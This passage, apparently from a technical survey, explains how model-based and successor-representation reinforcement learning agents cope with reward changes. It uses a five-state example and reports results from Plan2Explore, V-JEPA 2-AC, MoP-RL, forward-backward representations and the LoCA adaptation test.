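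Replanning after every action limits how much prediction errors build up, because each plan starts from a real observation. It also takes the most computation, so some systems execute several actions per plan. In an experiment in *When to Refine* (2026), the planner made a second plan only if the agent hadn't reached its goal after 25 commands.

Keeping the reward and dynamics models separate also helps when the physics changes but the task doesn't. In that case, *JEPA-TTT* (2026) freezes the reward model and keeps training the dynamics model while the agent is in use. In the examples shown, the outdated dynamics model scored a worse plan above a better one, and the updated model corrected the order.

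### How far the planner has to look

Whether planning in the row gives the right answer depends on the length of the simulated sequences. The table shows the first action each planner chooses in each state after the update. Some planners ignore everything after the last simulated step, while others add the old value of the state where the simulation ends. All of them search exhaustively, using the correct dynamics and the correct new rewards.

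| Planner | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, nothing beyond | right | right | right | right | right |
| Three steps, nothing beyond | left | left | right | right | right |
| One step, then old state values | right | left | left | left | left |
| Ten steps, then old state values | right | right | right | right | right |

The five-step planner acts correctly right away because both exits are within five steps of every state. SAC's critic would first have needed something like the eleven sweeps.

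The three-step planner goes wrong in s1 and s2 because the right exit is five steps away from s1 and four from s2. No simulated sequence reaches it, so the only reward the planner finds is the 1 at the left exit. The planner would make the same mistake if the left exit had always given 1, so the reward update isn't the cause.

The one-step planner fails because it uses the old state values, which still include the 4 that the left exit no longer gives. In s4 it scores a step left as 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 and a step right as 0.9 × 2.62 = 2.36. The planner has the new reward model, but no reward is within one step of s4, so the new model doesn't affect the choice.

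Looking further ahead reduces the influence of the old values only slowly. A $k$-step search that ends with the old values gives the same result as $k$ sweeps in the SAC example. The planner needs ten steps to choose correctly in all five states, compared with five when it uses no values at all. At a discount of 0.99, it would need roughly seventy steps with the old values and still only five without any.

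Practical planners often add a learned value anyway, since without one, nothing beyond the horizon affects the plan. Lengthening the horizon instead makes planning harder. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-JEPA 2* that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and that predictions get less accurate with every simulated step.

### Training a policy inside the model

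The dynamics model can also be used to recompute the values. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which alternated between taking real steps and updating on steps generated by a learned model. The Dreamer agents are the best-known recent examples. Dreamer starts from stored states, lets its policy choose actions, predicts the consequences with the dynamics model, and scores them with a reward model. It trains a value network on these imagined sequences and adjusts the policy to raise the predicted value. The trained policy then acts without search.

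After a reward update, such an agent has to retrain its outdated policy and value network, just as SAC does. In the row, that means the eleven sweeps, but the agent can do them entirely in simulation. A planner does no retraining, but it has to run a new search at every action. Which takes less computation depends on how often the reward changes compared with how often the agent acts. An agent that receives one reward update per 20,000 steps, as PEBBLE did on its walking tasks, can benefit from a retrained policy for a long time.

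Replaying a relabelled buffer needs no new experience either, so generating experience with a model helps only where the model can supply transitions that the buffer lacks. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) tests when this helps in three-by-three mazes. Every agent trained on all transitions from mazes with one wall, then had to find its way in mazes with two. The agents used the same value-learning method, but one replayed stored transitions, one trained on single steps that a learned model generated from stored states, and one trained on generated ten-step sequences. Young and colleagues varied how much data from the two-wall mazes the agents received, and repeated each condition 30 times.

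| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | Model, 1 step | Model, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only the cell furthest from the goal | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

The model had learned from the one-wall mazes how walls block movement, and it applied this to the new layouts. The replaying agent had to generalise the values directly and got them wrong. Young and colleagues also proved that, for deterministic environments with a fixed reward, learning a model first never leaves more candidate value functions than learning from the same transitions directly, and sometimes leaves fewer. The gain comes from generalisation, so the two approaches are equal if the model is a plain table. A table of the five-state row would therefore gain nothing over a relabelled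 buffer with the same transitions.

Without any data from the two-wall mazes, the two agents that used a model also failed, because their imagined experience always began in a recorded state. Young and colleagues note that planning at decision time would help, since a planner starts from the agent's current state.

However, the same errors in the dynamics model can distort a policy's predicted return more under a new reward. Timor and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. The bound adds a term for reward error to a term for dynamics error, and the dynamics term grows when the reward changes sharply between similar states.

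### A reward that arrives after the model

Sekar and colleagues tested whether a model learned without any reward can be used to train policies for rewards specified later. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without a task. It trains a policy in imagination, using disagreement among its five networks as a temporary reward. The researchers then give it a reward function. The agent scores its stored transitions with this function, fits a reward model to the scores, and trains a new policy inside the dynamics model, without taking another step in the environment.

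The Plan2Explore experiments used 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, 3.5 million steps of exploration, and a maximum score of 1,000 per task. One comparison agent was Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout its 3.5 million steps. Another explored by taking random actions, then trained its policy the same way as Plan2Explore.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Random exploration | Dreamer with reward |
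|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Reacher Hard | 67 | 4 | 438 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached about 81% of Dreamer's score without having seen the task. Results varied widely between tasks, and on Quadruped Walk it was barely better than random exploration. In a second test, the agent explored for one million steps and then collected 150,000 more with the reward available. It scored 644 on eight tasks, compared with 700 for Dreamer, which had the reward throughout.

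Sekar and colleagues also trained a Dreamer agent on data it collected only while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. When they gave it new rewards for running backward and for flipping in either direction, it did about as badly as random exploration on all three, even running backward, while Plan2Explore did well. Both agents could reuse their dynamics models, but Dreamer's had been trained on little except forward running, so it lacked data on the movements the new rewards required. When an agent learns its reward and its dynamics at the same time, early versions of the reward can narrow the data in the same way.

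Plan2Explore also had a known reward function, which scored every stored transition correctly and without human effort. When an agent learns its reward from people, they can compare only a small fraction of its behaviour, so the reward model will be much less reliable, even if the dynamics model is equally good.

### Goals given at test time

Since 2024, several groups have built world models (dynamics models of what a camera sees) that receive no reward at all in training. At test time, the user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns this picture into a goal state $z_g$, and CEM or a similar search looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost

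$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the latent state predicted at the end of the sequence. The goal picture takes over the job of the reward model, and a new picture is in effect a new reward.

Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on recorded behaviour in six simulated environments and tested it on random goals. In four of the environments, where they used 50 pairs of start and goal, it succeeded in 98% of attempts in a maze, 96% in a room with a wall, 92% with a robot arm, and 90% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. DreamerV3's world model, trained on the same data without rewards and used with the same kind of planning, matched it on the first two but reached only 64% and 30% on the others. DINO-WM still succeeded 82% of the time when the walls stood in places that did not occur in training, but only 34% of the time with new object shapes,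 so a reusable model is still limited to the kind of physics it has learned.

A planner doesn't always beat model-free methods. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner with five model-free methods on 23 datasets from two navigation environments. In a two-room test with plenty of good data, the planner reached the goal in 79.6% of attempts, the lowest rate of the six. The best model-free method, which learns how far apart states are, reached it in 100%. When no recorded path went through the door between the rooms, that method still scored 100%, while the planner fell to 34.4%. The planner did better with little data and with new room layouts. It also needed no retraining when the task changed from reaching the goal to avoiding it. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost and left the encoder and dynamics model unchanged. The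 planner was the only method they rated competitive in every setting.

Assran and colleagues took the approach to real robots. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a dynamics model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video without reward or task labels. They tested it in two laboratories that had contributed no data. Using the model to plan, the robots picked up a cup and put it in a given place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. The comparison was Octo, a robot policy trained on more than a million robot trajectories and then trained further by imitation on the whole collection from which the 62 hours came. It succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. These percentages are rough because there were only ten attempts per task in each laboratory, but the gap is large.

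The pick-and-place task resembles a sequence of reward updates. The robot received three goal pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It planned towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Each switch changed the score and took effect immediately, with no retraining.

The three pictures also made up for a short horizon. In the timing tests, V-JEPA 2-AC searched only one action ahead. That is enough when every step towards the goal makes the camera image look more like the goal picture, but not when the robot first has to move away from the goal to fetch the object. This is why Assran and colleagues say pick-and-place without intermediate pictures needs longer planning. The three-step planner in s1 has the same problem, since its reward is too far away to affect the score. Intermediate goals solve this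 problem, but someone has to supply them.

Planning just one step ahead took V-JEPA 2-AC 16 seconds per action on one graphics processor, and a planner based on Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes. The later LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It beats DINO-WM on Push-T but does worse on the simple two-room task, and Maes and colleagues list short horizons among its limits. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) saves more time by training a policy alongside the dynamics model. The policy proposes actions, the dynamics model predicts where they lead, and the system picks the best. This produces 32.3 times as many plans per second as CEM and raises the success rate on tasks involving contact to 89.7%, from 28.6% for earlier models. Because the proposals come from recorded behaviour, the policy probably helps less when a new goal requires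 actions that nobody recorded.

Success rates on the standard tests are now high. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% in the two-room task, 98% on Push-T and 87% on a task with a robot arm and a cube. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same method as V-JEPA 2-AC, but with a much larger collection of demonstrations from several kinds of robot.

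These scores depend on the encoder as well as the dynamics model, because the encoder determines which states count as close to the goal. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, a plain model succeeded on Push-T 72.2% of the time when the scene always looked the same, but 9.1% of the time when the scene had 24 different appearances. Training the model to also predict the action between two successive states, which favours features the agent can affect, raised the success rate with 24 appearances to 77.2%.

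### Planning with a reward learned from people

A goal picture can specify only one desired outcome, and it doesn't contain the errors of a partly trained reward model. MoP-RL is a closer test of planning with a reward learned from preference comparisons. It trains its dynamics model first and then keeps it fixed. As comparisons come in, it updates the reward model, and CEM plans with the latest version.

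Liu and colleagues tested MoP-RL against PEBBLE, giving both the same number of comparisons from a scripted judge. In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal in every test after 30 further attempts in the environment. PEBBLE succeeded in 81.3% of tests after 100 attempts and needed 200 to succeed in all of them. When the agent saw the maze only as images, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of tests and PEBBLE in none. Pretraining MoP-RL's reward model on ten imperfect demonstrations raised its success rate to 68.8%. In a simulated task of scratching a person's itch, MoP-RL scored −26.9 after 8 attempts and PEBBLE −46.1 after 100.

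These counts leave out the data for the dynamics model. In the simple maze, MoP-RL collected 1,000 trajectories before it learned any reward, while PEBBLE's exploration phase used 150. In total, MoP-RL needed 1,030 trajectories to reach a perfect score for a single user, and PEBBLE needed 350.

Liu and colleagues argue that the initial data collection is worthwhile when one dynamics model serves several people with different preferences. On their numbers, if both agents reuse what they collected before learning a reward, each new user requires 30 more trajectories with MoP-RL and 200 with PEBBLE. Both agents need 1,150 trajectories in total for five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer from the sixth user on. That estimate assumes that every user's reward is as easy to learn as the first, and that MoP-RL's initial 1,000 trajectories cover the states those users care about. In the image-based maze,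 MoP-RL was already ahead with one user, because PEBBLE failed even with 5,000 exploratory trajectories and 3,300 more during training.

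## Successor representations: storing where a policy leads

A planner has to search before every action, and a policy trained inside a dynamics model needs retraining after every reward update. An agent can avoid much of this work by storing, for each state, how often its policy will go on to visit every other state. These predictions contain no rewards, so they stay correct after a reward update. They also cover many steps, so the agent doesn't have to simulate each one.

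### Visits times reward

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this summary, the successor representation. He argued that a learning system should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. For a policy $\pi$, the representation is a table of expected discounted visits:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[s_t=s'] \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

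The symbol $\mathbb{1}[s_t=s']$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is then visits times reward, summed over all states:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,R^\pi(s')$$

Here $R^\pi(s')$ is the reward that the agent expects from its next step when it is in $s'$ and follows $\pi$.

The visits obey a recursion like the Bellman equation, in which being in $s'$ takes the place of the reward:

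$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{1}[s=s'] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[M^\pi(s_{t+1},s') \mid s_t=s\big]$$

An agent can therefore learn the visits from single steps, as a model-free agent learns action values, without having to predict the next state. This is why *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* treats the successor representation as a way for a brain to make seemingly model-based choices with model-free learning.

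### The row after the reward update

Before the reward update, the best policy in the five-state row was to go left in every state. An agent that learned the state visits under this policy stores the following table.

| Starting in | Visits to s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
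| s5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Under this policy the agent earns a reward only in s1, where it exits. Multiplying the first column by the old reward of 4 gives the old state values. When the left exit's reward drops to 1, the agent multiplies the same column by 1 and gets 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. These values are exact for an agent that keeps going left, and computing them takes one multiplication per state.

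Going left is no longer the best policy, though. The agent can do one step of policy improvement by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the highest reward plus discounted value. In s5, the right exit gives 2 and a step left gives 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, so the agent now exits right. In s4, a step right gives only 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.59, because the stored visits for s5 are for a policy that walks back to the left exit. A step left gives 0.729, so the agent still goes left. It also goes left in s1, s2 and s3, so one step of improvement has corrected only one of the five states.

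To correct the others, the agent has to learn the state visits of its improved policy and then improve the policy again. Each round corrects one more state, so the agent needs five rounds.

The values recomputed under the new reward are still a better starting point than the old ones. Starting from them, the synchronous sweeps from the SAC example reach the optimal values in five sweeps instead of eleven. None of the recomputed values is above the optimal value, because they are what an actual policy earns under the new reward.

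### Successor features and a library of policies

A table of visits has one entry for every pair of states, which is impossible for a robot or a video game. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features $\phi$ and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top \mathbf{w}, \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}$$

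The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sums of the features when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. All the information about the reward is in the weights $\mathbf{w}$. After a reward update, the agent keeps $\psi^\pi$ and fits new weights. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes this fit as a linear regression on a few scored samples.

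The row needs only two features, one that equals 1 on the left exit and one that equals 1 on the right exit. The reward update changes the weights from (4, 2) to (1, 2). For an agent in s3 that steps left and keeps going left, the successor features are (0.81, 0), so the value falls from 3.24 to 0.81.

Barreto and colleagues dealt with the outdated policy by storing several. In each state, the agent takes the action that looks best under any of the stored policies:

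$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

They call this generalised policy improvement, and they proved that with exact action values the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy in every state. Suppose the agent in the row had also stored the successor features of "always go right", perhaps from an earlier version of the reward. In s1 it would compare 1 for exiting left with 1.31 for walking right, and it would go right there and in the other four states without further learning. The combined policy can also do better than every stored policy. If both exits gave 2, for example, the agent would walk to the nearer one, which neither stored policy always does.

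If the library holds only "always go left", the method reduces to the single improvement step that corrects s5. Barreto and colleagues bound the loss in such cases:

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert \mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the new weight vector, $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the features, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the action values. The bound shrinks as the new reward gets closer to an old one. For the row, the bound is useless. The weights moved by 3, so it limits the loss to 2 ÷ 0.1 × 3 = 60, but no policy can earn more than 2. The bound would be more useful with small, frequent reward updates than with one large correction.

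In the first experiment, the agent walked through four rooms, picked up objects of three kinds and headed for a goal. The reward for each kind of object changed at random every 20,000 steps, 250 times in total. PEBBLE also updated its reward model every 20,000 steps in its walking tasks, although such updates usually change the reward less than these random changes did. The successor-feature agent's average return was more than twice that of an agent that reused old policies in another way, and that agent earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. Agents that had to learn their features from the first 20 tasks also soon did well, and they did so faster than the agent with perfect features.

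The agent stored a new set of successor features each time the reward weights changed, so its memory use grew with the number of changes. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a set only when the new weights are far from all the stored ones.

In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 target positions and also improved on 8 others. The designers had used the negative distances to all 12 targets as features, so the features already contained everything the unseen rewards depended on. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features.

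### Changed rewards and changed transitions in people

If the environment's transitions change, the predicted visits stored in a successor representation become wrong, and the agent can't correct them without experiencing the whole path again. The devaluation experiments described earlier changed only the reward, so they can't distinguish this kind of agent from one with a full dynamics model.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on changes in rewards and changes in transitions between states. Participants first learned two separate sequences of three states, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one. They then began in the middle of each sequence, so they never revisited the two starting states. In some games, the two final rewards had swapped. In others, the rewards stayed where they were,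 but each middle state now led to the other sequence's end. Participants then said which starting state they preferred. Both changes reversed the correct answer.

| Kind of learner | Reverses after the rewards swap | Reverses after the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, stored values only | no | no |
| Successor representation | yes | no |
| Model-based | yes | yes |

Momennejad and colleagues found in two experiments that people adjusted better to swapped rewards than to swapped transitions. But people still adjusted somewhat to swapped transitions, which a pure successor representation would not allow. The researchers therefore favoured a mixture of a successor representation and some model-based computation.

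A model-based learner could produce a similar pattern if it learned new rewards faster than new transitions, so the pattern alone doesn't show which computation people use. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* used a similar task with 130 low-risk drinkers and also simulated such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

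### One representation for every reward

A library of policies helps only if one of them suits the new reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, tried to learn the whole range of policies in advance. Their agent describes each possible task by a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers and has a policy $\pi_z$ for every such vector. It trains two networks without any reward. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent goes if it takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$, and the backward network $B(s',a')$ summarises how to get to $s'$ and take action $a'$ there. Training pushes the product of the two towards the discounted visits:

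$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the training data that each state and action makes up. When a reward arrives, the agent works out its task vector and acts:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big], \qquad \pi_{z_r}(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

Multiplying the visits by the reward gives $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$, the action value of policy $\pi_z$ under the reward $r$. The agent picks the policy whose vector is $z_r$. By definition, that policy always takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is its own action value under $r$. Any policy that always takes the best action according to its own action values is optimal.

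With a learned reward, updating the policy takes one pass over stored data. The system relabels the buffer with the reward model's scores, as PEBBLE does, then averages the product of each score and $B$, which determines the policy without retraining. Touati and Ollivier note that the reward model can come from any source.

The task vector can also be learned from preference comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a clip's total score is the same weighted sum of the clip's total features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, fitting the task vector is then an ordinary logistic regression with $d$ unknowns, a much smaller problem than training a reward network. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) applies reward-free representations to preference-based learning from fixed datasets.

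Touati and Ollivier tested the agent on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. With the largest $d$ they tried, it reached arbitrary goals about as reliably as agents trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it also handled rewards that goal-reaching agents can't, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places.

### Scores on unseen rewards

Researchers now call agents of this type behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that trains on reward-free data and then produces approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards, without further learning or planning. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes one for humanoid robots that is built on forward-backward representations and uses motion-capture recordings to regularise its movements. A user can give it a reward or a movement to follow without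 retraining it.

The most recent scores come from *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares five ways of learning the features on nine simulated tasks of crossing a maze or moving objects with a robot arm. Most such agents find the task vector $z$ by least squares, minimising the average squared gap between the true reward and $\phi^\top z$. Tu and colleagues added a correction that keeps states with high rewards scoring above the rest.

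| Features | Success with least squares | Success with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. With least squares, the forward-backward agent succeeded 77.5% of the time in a medium-sized maze and 1.9% of the time when it had to move two cubes. Having to infer the task doesn't fully explain the low scores, since an agent trained directly to reach goals, using HILP's representation, averaged 37.7%.

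Research groups also report different results for the same method. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) reimplemented the competing methods for *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* because earlier reports disagreed. Their forward-backward agent succeeded 2% of the time with a single cube, while the one Tu and colleagues tested succeeded 50.4% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a circular dependency. The forward network has to predict where the policies go, but the policies are defined by the forward network, so each changes while the other is learning. The usual proof that value learning converges doesn't apply, and it is not known whether the method converges. In an environment with three states and three actions, the method's predicted visits still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

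Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the state visits of the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. In the three-state environment, its errors fell below one millionth. It averaged 645 points on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, against 246 for the original, but scored slightly lower on four walking tasks (379 against 400).

A single improvement step has the same weakness in the row, and how much it matters depends on the agent that collected the data. If that agent always went left, the step corrects the policy only in s5. If it moved at random, the new rewards give s1 to s5 values of 0.82, 0.72, 0.77, 1.00 and 1.45, so the improved policy goes right in s3, s4 and s5 but still goes left in s1 and s2.

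### Rewards the task vector cannot express

Zheng and colleagues proved that a forward-backward representation can be exact for every reward only if $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs. The row would need ten dimensions, one for each number in its full reward list. With fewer, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the action values, and a bigger network doesn't help. With continuous states, no finite $d$ is enough.

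According to Touati and Ollivier, the loss is that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. They expected a small $d$ to preserve broad, long-range patterns of reward and blur local detail. In a grid maze with $d = 25$, their agent often stopped next to its goal.

In the row, blurring the reward can completely change what the agent does. Suppose the features can express only rewards that change by the same amount from each state to the next, and credit each exit's reward to the state the agent leaves from. The true rewards for s1 to s5 are then 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2. If all five states are equally common in the data, the least-squares fit is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. State s4, whose true reward is 0, scores four times as much as s1. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will pace between s4 and s5 for ever, which is worth about 9, instead of leaving. A reward of 1 for s3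 alone would be fitted as 0.2 everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to go to s3.

Least squares makes this worse when good states are rare, because it mostly fits the many states that don't matter. Tu and colleagues proved that the loss in performance is at most the largest error in the reward multiplied by how much the chosen policy's state visits differ from the best policy's. A poor fit is therefore harmless if the agent still visits the same states as often as it would under the best policy, which is why their correction protects the ranking of states.

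Adding dimensions doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the medium-sized maze with HILP features, the success rate of least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 dimensions to 9.2% with 500, while the corrected version stayed between 79% and 88% at every size tested. A few practice episodes with the new reward didn't reliably help. Two methods that adjusted the task vector over 20 scored episodes averaged 20.8% and 27.7% across the nine tasks and five kinds of features. Without any practice episodes, least squares averaged 28.7% and the correction averaged 35.1%.

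*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an agent trained on a fixed dataset can misjudge actions missing from it.

All the scores above depend on a reward that the experimenters can compute for as many stored states as they like. With human judges, labels are scarce, and the agent has to choose which states to ask about. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) covers the related case in which the agent sees rewards only for states it visits. The agent tracks its uncertainty about the reward and follows the task vector that looks best among those still plausible. More labels won't help if the features don't capture what people care about. For example, features that track only a simulated walker's speed would give the same score to walking on one leg and on two at the same speed.

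## Where reward and dynamics get mixed together

A planner can use a new reward at once, and an agent with successor features needs only new reward weights. Both rely on stored predictions about the world that don't depend on the old reward, but in trained systems they often do. The old reward can influence the dynamics model through the training data, the training objective or the way the agent plans, and this causes errors when the reward changes. The reward model can also pick up assumptions about the dynamics, because people judge behaviour partly by where it is likely to lead. Those assumptions cause errors when the dynamics change.

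### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test of whether an agent adapts to a new reward as a model-based agent should. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The episode ends when the agent reaches T1 or T2, which are on opposite sides of the environment. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, the same as the exits of the five-state row. The agent can't leave a zone around T1 once it has entered.

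The agent first trains from starting points all over the environment. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1, and every training episode starts inside the zone, so the agent can learn the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment. The test is whether it now heads for T2 from outside the zone, which requires combining the new reward with what it learned earlier about getting to T2. A model-free agent fails because it never visits the states whose values have to change.

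In the original version, the agent then trains in the whole environment, and the score counts how much of this training it needs. The experimenters pause at intervals and record the fraction $f_i$ of test episodes that reach T2 in time. With $\Delta$ training steps between tests, the score is

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

Van Seijen and colleagues measured the regret of several agents in a grid of 25 by 4 cells. An agent that has already adapted has a regret of 0.

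| Agent | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ) (model-free) | 14.9 |
| Learned model, updating the value of the current state only | 1.7 |
| Learned model, recomputing all values at every step | 0 |

The agent in the last row still scored 0 when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth or added an irrelevant variable that multiplied the number of states by five, even though both changes made it learn the original task much more slowly. So the test measures whether an agent uses its model to spread new information, not how fast it learned the model.

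*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) makes the test pass-or-fail. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return from starting points everywhere while still training inside the zone.

### Three similar agents, one of which adapts

Wan and colleagues compared three agents that store their models as tables and differ in only two details. The test was a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction.

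| Agent | What its model predicts | Which value it recomputes at each step | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | one step ahead | that of a random state | yes |
| mb-1-c | one step ahead | that of the current state | no |
| mb-2-r | two steps ahead | that of a random state | no |

All three learned the original task about equally well, so a test on one fixed reward would not have told them apart.

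The five-state row shows why mb-1-c fails. Suppose s1 is the zone, so an agent in s1 can only leave by the left exit. After the reward drops, the agent trains only in s1 and corrects the value of s1 from 4 to 1. The other four states keep their old values of 3.60, 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62. In s2, a step left is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a step right 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so the agent steps right. In s3, a step left is worth 0.9 × 3.60 = 3.24 and a step right 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.62, so it steps left. It walks back and forth between s2 and s3 and never collects a reward.

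Wan and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the grid, where both agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned close to nothing. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, did better because it kept walking to T1 and collecting the remaining reward of 1. An agent that has only partly adapted can therefore do worse than one that hasn't adapted at all.

The two-step agent, mb-2-r, fails because its model includes the old policy. Where the agent ends up two steps after an action depends on its second step, and the training data came from an agent that headed for T1. In the row, if the agent steps right from s4 and then follows its old policy, it steps left, back to s4. The two-step model therefore contains no route from s4 to the right exit, although the exit is only two steps away. It also predicts a reward of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for stepping left from s2, and the agent would have to revisit s2 to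 correct that. A one-step model stores the reward of 4 only in the entry for leaving s1, and the agent does revisit s1.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured this effect for three prediction lengths. The middle column gives the regret for learning the task from scratch.

| Model | Ordinary regret, in thousands of steps | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 steps | 40.3 | 24.9 |
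| 5 steps | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Longer predictions helped the agent learn a single task but almost eliminated its ability to adapt, so someone who tuned an agent on a fixed reward would choose the five-step model. Successor representations have a related weakness because the state visits they store also depend on a particular policy, but they keep the rewards separate.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

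*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, published in 2019, introduced MuZero, an agent that learns a model and searches ahead in it before every move. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, with a second goal added at the bottom. In its best setting, MuZero's LoCA regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) and 0 for an ideal agent. MuZero adapted only partly, although it had set records on much harder games.

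Wan and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to the mechanism in mb-1-c, since MuZero computes new value targets only for states it has visited. MuZero's search also concentrates on actions recommended by its policy network, which learned under the old reward. Van Seijen and colleagues varied the amount of noise added to those recommendations. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the regret from 5,900 to 2,200, which fits this explanation. At 0.4 the regret rose to 4,400, and at 0.6 and above MuZero no longer learned the right policy.

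Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet, which plans by search in a learned latent model, and DreamerV2, which trains a policy inside one. Both had to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets using only camera images. One version of each agent kept all its old data when the reward changed. The other cleared its replay buffer at that moment and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions, which requires knowing that the reward has changed. Neither agent adapted in either version.

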